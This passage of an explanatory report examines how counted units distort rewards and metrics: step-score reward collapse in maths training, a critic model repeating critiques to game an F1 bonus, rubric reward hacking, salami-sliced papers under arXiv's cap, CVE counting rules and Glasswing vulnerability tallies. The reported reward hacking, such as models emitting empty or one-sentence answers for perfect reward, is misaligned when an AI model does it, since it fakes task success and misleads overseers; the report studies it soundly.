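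The small model Qwen2-1.5B solved 24.9% of the problems on the MATH test before training and 30.6% after training on right answers alone. With the step scores added, it solved only 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

The usual remedies for long answers didn't reliably help when Gao and colleagues added nonsense or repeated steps to correct solutions. With a fixed deduction per step, many of the altered solutions still scored higher than the originals, because a step whose reward exceeds the deduction raises the total. Dividing the reward by the solution's length also gave the altered version a higher score if the last sentence was repeated enough times.

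They proposed two other remedies:

- Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.98 earns 0 and one scoring 0.2 earns −0.7. Additional good steps then gain nothing.
- Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one and ignores the last step. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9, which is the first step's score, and this holds for any number of steps.

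With both remedies, the model solved 31.4% of the problems. The remedies prevented the collapse, but using step scores was less than one point better than rewarding only right answers. Clip also creates a small incentive to merge steps, because two bad steps receive twice the penalty of one bad step that contains both.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a sum that avoids some of these problems, in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. As with Core's logarithmic weights for claims, splitting a step leaves the total unchanged, provided that the model's probabilities for the parts multiply to its probability for the whole step. A pointless step that is certain to be correct adds log 1 = 0. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a solution with no steps gets the highest possible total.

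### The minimum rule

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues trace the failure of sums to how training assigns credit. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. They illustrate this with a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six try to solve it.

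| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

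The sum makes the thinking steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well. After enough such updates, the model writes only thinking steps and never solves the problem. The main failure therefore resembles padding, not splitting, because the model kept the kind of step that scored well and stopped writing the kind that risked a bad score.

Under the minimum rule, a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, the team approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, which lets them keep the rest of the training program unchanged. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so the reward stays within the range of a single score however long the solution gets.

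Training with the sum collapsed after 25 rounds, even when the team added rewards for right answers. The next table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 rounds | About 30% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

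Runs with the minimum rule also matched the accuracy of training on right answers in about 30% as many rounds. The combined reward's lead depends heavily on one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the two rewards above it in the table both scored 60%. On the other four tests, all three averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined reward also came first by two to three points with two other starting models, so it probably helps, but by less than the five-point gap suggests.

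The minimum rule removes the incentive to add steps, but the model can still be rewarded for leaving them out. After 270 rounds of training on step scores alone, the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it doesn't mark these openings as wrong. Rewarding correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this during the team's runs.

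Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw a similar collapse with a different process reward model. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 rounds, the model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward was a perfect 1.0, and its accuracy was 0%. The sentence isn't false and contains no mathematics, so it has no mathematical errors.

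A minimum rule therefore needs a way to penalize empty answers, such as a check of the final result. With such a penalty in place, there are no reports from these experiments of a model gaining by splitting its steps.

### Keeping step rewards smaller than the goal

Agents that operate websites face a similar problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent rewarded for each useful action may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. The guide recommends giving these extra rewards only if the agent reaches the goal. But an agent that never succeeds at first would then have no rewards to learn from. The guide therefore keeps rewards for progress that a program verifies by checking the state of the website instead of counting actions.

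*ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a model to divide its reasoning into branches that run at the same time, and rewarded it for the resulting speed. The model could have earned this reward by adding redundant branches, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it did. They capped the speed reward and gave it a small weight so that correctness mattered most. The model also started from good examples of how to divide a problem, so it is hard to know how much the cap contributed.

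### A critic that repeated itself

No team in the factuality experiments reported a model that learned on its own to repeat a claim, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported this for critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models to compare two answers, write critiques and name the better answer. A model can choose the better answer for bad reasons, so they also rewarded it for making the same points as a human critic.

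The first version of this reward measured only recall of the human's points, so the model wrote far too many critiques and its benchmark results got worse. The team then switched to F1, which also measures precision. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its answers became very long and its reward for critiques rose, while it chose the better answer less often.

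The reward's formula suggests that a critic could gain by repeating itself. A critic that names the better answer gets a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human made four points, and the critic writes four critiques, two of which match. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so there is no bonus. If the critic repeats one matching critique and the program counts it again, precision rises to 0.6 and F1 to about 0.55, which earns the full bonus. As with the h-index, a small change in what counts as a separate item can push the score over a threshold.

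The comparison in this experiment relies on a language model, and the team changed its instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments. They describe the problem and this fix in a short appendix without measurements, so it is unclear how often the trained model repeated itself or how well the new instructions work. Still, this is the clearest case here of a model learning to duplicate units without examples or instructions that encouraged it.

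### Rubric rewards

Rubrics can also serve as training rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, uses the weighted share of criteria satisfied as the reward, the same measure used in rubric-based evaluation. The model being trained can't split a criterion, because someone else wrote the list. It can only learn which criteria are easy to satisfy or appear to satisfy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Three leading models then checked the grader's decisions. With the weak grader on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

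The team sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. If a criterion asks for a drug and its dose, for example, an answer that names only the drug should fail, but a lenient grader may pass it. Splitting the criterion in two would give the answer half the credit and leave less room for leniency, so a finer division could make the score harder to exploit in these cases. The team didn't test this, and most false credits had other causes.

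A better grader can't repair an incomplete rubric. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to whether an answer contained something, and only about 9% to whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. During training, answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the medical rubrics preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges of the same kind without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

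On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. The decline does fit the incentives, since adding a relevant-looking sentence may meet another criterion and seldom lowers the score.

Other researchers are working on detecting and preventing reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grader known biases to observe when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing.

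Randomly removing criteria makes it harder to tailor answers to a fixed list, but it doesn't correct for duplicate criteria. If three of five equally weighted criteria duplicate one another, they make up three fifths of the full rubric and, on average, three fifths of a random selection of any given size.

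## Counts of papers and software flaws produced with AI

A benchmark or rubric fixes the list of items before a model starts work. Nobody can list next month's research papers or undiscovered software flaws, so the people who write the papers and report the flaws partly decide how many will be counted. The same experiments can become one paper or three, and one piece of faulty code can lead to one security report or several. With AI, both papers and reports take much less work to produce.

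### Dividing research into smaller papers

A least publishable unit is the smallest piece of research that a journal or preprint server will accept as a paper. Cutting one study into several such pieces is called salami slicing. Each piece has its own title and results, so later papers can cite it separately. Splitting a Google Scholar record, by contrast, only changes how the database lists finished work.

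Suppose an author has five papers with 10, 9, 8, 8 and 7 citations, and is about to publish a study that 12 later papers will use. If the author splits the study into several papers, the effect on their h-index depends on how many of those papers each later paper cites.

| How the author publishes the study | Citations of the new papers | h |
|---|---|---|
| One paper | 12 | 6 |
| Three papers, and each later paper cites one of them | 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
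| Three papers, and each later paper cites two of them | 8, 8, 8 | 7 |
| Three papers, and each later paper cites all three | 12, 12, 12 | 7 |

Slicing lowers the h-index here if the 12 citations are divided among the pieces, and raises it if most readers cite more than one piece. An author can encourage readers to cite both papers by describing the data in one and the method in the other, so that anyone who uses the study needs both. This division can also be justified, since some readers may want only the data.

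The time needed to write several papers used to discourage researchers from slicing their results. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used the AI tool Prism to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that never took place. Wimmer's paper was fabricated, but someone with real results could write a separate paper on each part of them just as quickly.

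### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain, and arXiv introduced the cap as a "stopgap" while it works out what is reasonable and improves its moderation.

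arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second only two. The latest month's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. According to 闻乐, submissions in the category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled overall.

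Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more salami papers and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

The moderators may well be right about salami papers, but the figures are counts of submissions, not studies, and don't show how common such papers are. Boboris also describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across open-access repositories, so the growth can't come only from new authors. But researchers who finish studies faster will also submit more, and Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let people get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Measuring slicing would require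 comparing papers by the same authors and checking how many report parts of a single study.

Submissions kept rising after the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the total for October as 42,152, a new record. That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average. The cap may have slowed this growth, but one month is too short to tell.

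A limit per person doesn't limit the total much. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure. A paper also counts only toward the limit of the person who uploads it, so five co-authors who take turns can submit ten papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way.

The cap makes slicing less attractive for someone who works alone. Splitting a study into four papers uses up two months' allowance, while submitting it as one leaves room for three others in that time. Thin papers are also risky because rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to 闻乐. But the cap also restricts a researcher who makes three separate discoveries in one month. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have.

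### When related software flaws share an identifier

Security researchers have written rules for a similar counting problem. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier, so that everyone calls it by the same name. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to assign these identifiers. Many of these organisations are software suppliers, and others include research groups and companies that run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

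The main test in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) is whether developers can fix two flaws independently. If they can, each flaw should get its own identifier. If one condition causes harm only in combination with another, the two count as one flaw. The rules give the example of a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs.

Suppose a program stores an image's size in bytes in a field that can hold numbers up to 65,535. An image of 300 by 300 pixels, with one byte per pixel, needs 90,000 bytes, so the field wraps around and stores 24,464 instead. This integer overflow makes the program reserve only 24,464 bytes of memory. When it writes all 90,000, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which is a buffer overflow. Correcting the size calculation removes both problems, so they share one identifier.

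If the same program also copies the image's file name without checking its length, a long name could cause another buffer overflow. Correcting the size calculation would not prevent this second overflow, so it gets its own identifier.

The rules also cover flaws that affect several products and cases where the authority is unsure:

| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Developers can fix two flaws independently | One each |
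| The authority is unsure whether they can | One for both |
| Several products contain the same faulty code | One for all of them |
| Several products have the same kind of flaw in separate code | One each |
| The authority is unsure whether the products share code | One each |

When the authority is in doubt, the rules therefore call for a single identifier in one case and several in another. They also leave room for judgement. For example, if a repair turns out to be incomplete, the authority may treat what remains as a new flaw or keep the old identifier.

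Whoever finds a software flaw usually can't choose how many identifiers it gets. The authority whose remit best covers the flaw, often the product's supplier, has the first right to assign them. If the flaw is already public and this authority declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a higher-level body in the programme decides whether another authority should assign them.

Authorities may later merge or split identifiers, but this leaves more of a trace than doing the same to records on Google Scholar. After a merge, the authority has to reject any published identifier that is no longer needed and explain why. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the decision.

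Counting mistakes still happen. An older guide, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, lists as causes too little information about how products share code, authorities that assign separate identifiers without consulting each other, and typing errors.

### What reviewers found behind Anthropic's count

AI developers also publish counts of flaws that nobody has yet assessed under these rules. The best-documented example in 2026 is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 "candidate vulnerabilities" from six months of scanning. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

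A candidate flaw may be a false alarm, a flaw that someone else has already reported, or one of several symptoms of the same mistake. Anthropic's post also mentions CyberGym, an academic benchmark on which models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Reporting a flaw twice or in pieces can raise a running total of candidates, but it can't raise a CyberGym score because the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks.

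Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has reviewed it several times. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

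| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The total grew by nearly 12,000 in two months, while the number of fixes grew by 15. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings but 3% of the public ones. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that the ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. Adding the 217 fixed flaws gives 5,083, of which about 4% have fixes.

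A low share of fixes doesn't show that the findings are false, because most of them have not reached a maintainer and maintainers need time to repair the rest. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German website KIberblick, checks VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own figures and concludes that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a reading that the figures don't support. It also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. The ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair.

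VulnCheck also found 442 CVE identifiers that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November. Attackers are known to have exploited two of these flaws. The project aims to find flaws before attackers do, so this low number could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that the project succeeded.

The duplicates, which make up 4.4% of all findings, are the clearest sign that the total overstates the number of new flaws. But probably only findings that someone has followed up are labeled as duplicates, and if all the duplicates are in the public part of the ledger, they make up 22.5% of it. The jump from 2 to 1,654 in two months may partly reflect better bookkeeping, because Anthropic had only just resumed updating the ledger after a gap of more than three months.

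According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. This is another reason to be cautious about such counts, but it doesn't show that anyone counted one flaw several times.

VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic treats duplicates and withdrawn findings in its "true positive rate", the share of checked findings that turn out to be real. This rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. A duplicate can be a real flaw, so the rate can be high even if many findings are duplicates. Counting confirmed flaws more than once would also raise the rate, but neither VulnCheck nor KIberblick shows that this is why Anthropic's rate rose.

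These reviews contain no evidence that Anthropic or its models inflated the count by splitting flaws. To find any, a reviewer would have to look for separate findings that a single repair resolves. Dividing the 37,966 findings by the 442 identifiers would not be a fair test, because most findings have not been through the process that assigns identifiers.

### Incident counts reward merging

A company benefits from a high count of discovered flaws when it wants to show how capable its model is. A low count of accidents and other harmful events looks better, so the company gains by merging them. Software suppliers have the same incentive to merge when they assign identifiers to flaws in their own products.

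The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, defines an incident as an event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, allegedly with the involvement of an AI system. Several news articles about one event count as one incident. If a later event has the same causes, involves the same AI system and leads to similar harm, the editors list it as a variant under the first incident instead of giving it a new number.

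If a fault in an AI agent causes it to delete files at 12 companies over three months, counting by affected company gives 12 incidents, while counting the way the database treats variants gives one. Both counts are defensible, because the first reflects how much harm occurred and the second how many different things went wrong. A developer that publishes only its own total can choose the lower number without hiding any event.

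Thresholds can reverse the incentive. If a regulator reviews any developer with five or more incidents, the developer benefits from reporting the 12 events as one. If developers have to report only incidents that affect more than ten companies, the developer benefits from dividing the events into two groups of six. The h-index also rewards both splitting and merging because of a threshold. Publishing the number of affected companies next to the number of incidents would remove most of the advantage in either case.

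### Comparing the remedies

Written counting rules are the most direct remedy because they define what counts as one unit. They work best when there is a practical test, such as whether developers can fix two flaws independently. Research papers have no comparable test. Most studies have parts that an author could publish separately, so a rule allowing one paper per separable result would encourage researchers to split studies into more papers.

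The people who apply the rules also shouldn't gain from the result. The database's editors are in a better position to count incidents than the developers involved. The CVE Program only partly meets this condition. The finder of a flaw, who may want a high count, usually doesn't decide how many flaws to count, but the supplier, who may want a low count, often does.

A cap on submissions is quick to introduce and easy to enforce because it requires no judgement about what counts as one study. But it also does the least to distinguish splitting from real productivity, and co-authors can get around it by dividing submissions among themselves. arXiv has taken other steps that depend more on content. According to Gault, it announced in May 2026 that it would ban people for a year if they submitted AI slop. The ban could deter people from submitting fabricated papers, but it would hardly affect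 someone who submits a carefully written slice of a real study.

Counting outcomes, such as fixes, makes it less useful to report the same flaw several times, since one fix may resolve all the reports. But the number of fixes also depends on how much time maintainers have, and a finder could raise it by concentrating on flaws that are easy to fix. The CVE Program assigns identifiers to flaws whether or not a fix exists, because users also need to know about unfixed flaws. For papers, the nearest equivalent to a fix is a citation, and authors can buy citations.

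A developer could report the number of candidate flaws found with AI, the number that people have confirmed after removing duplicates, and the number fixed. Anthropic's ledger already contains much of this. If the developer also grouped findings that share a repair, reviewers could check directly for splitting.
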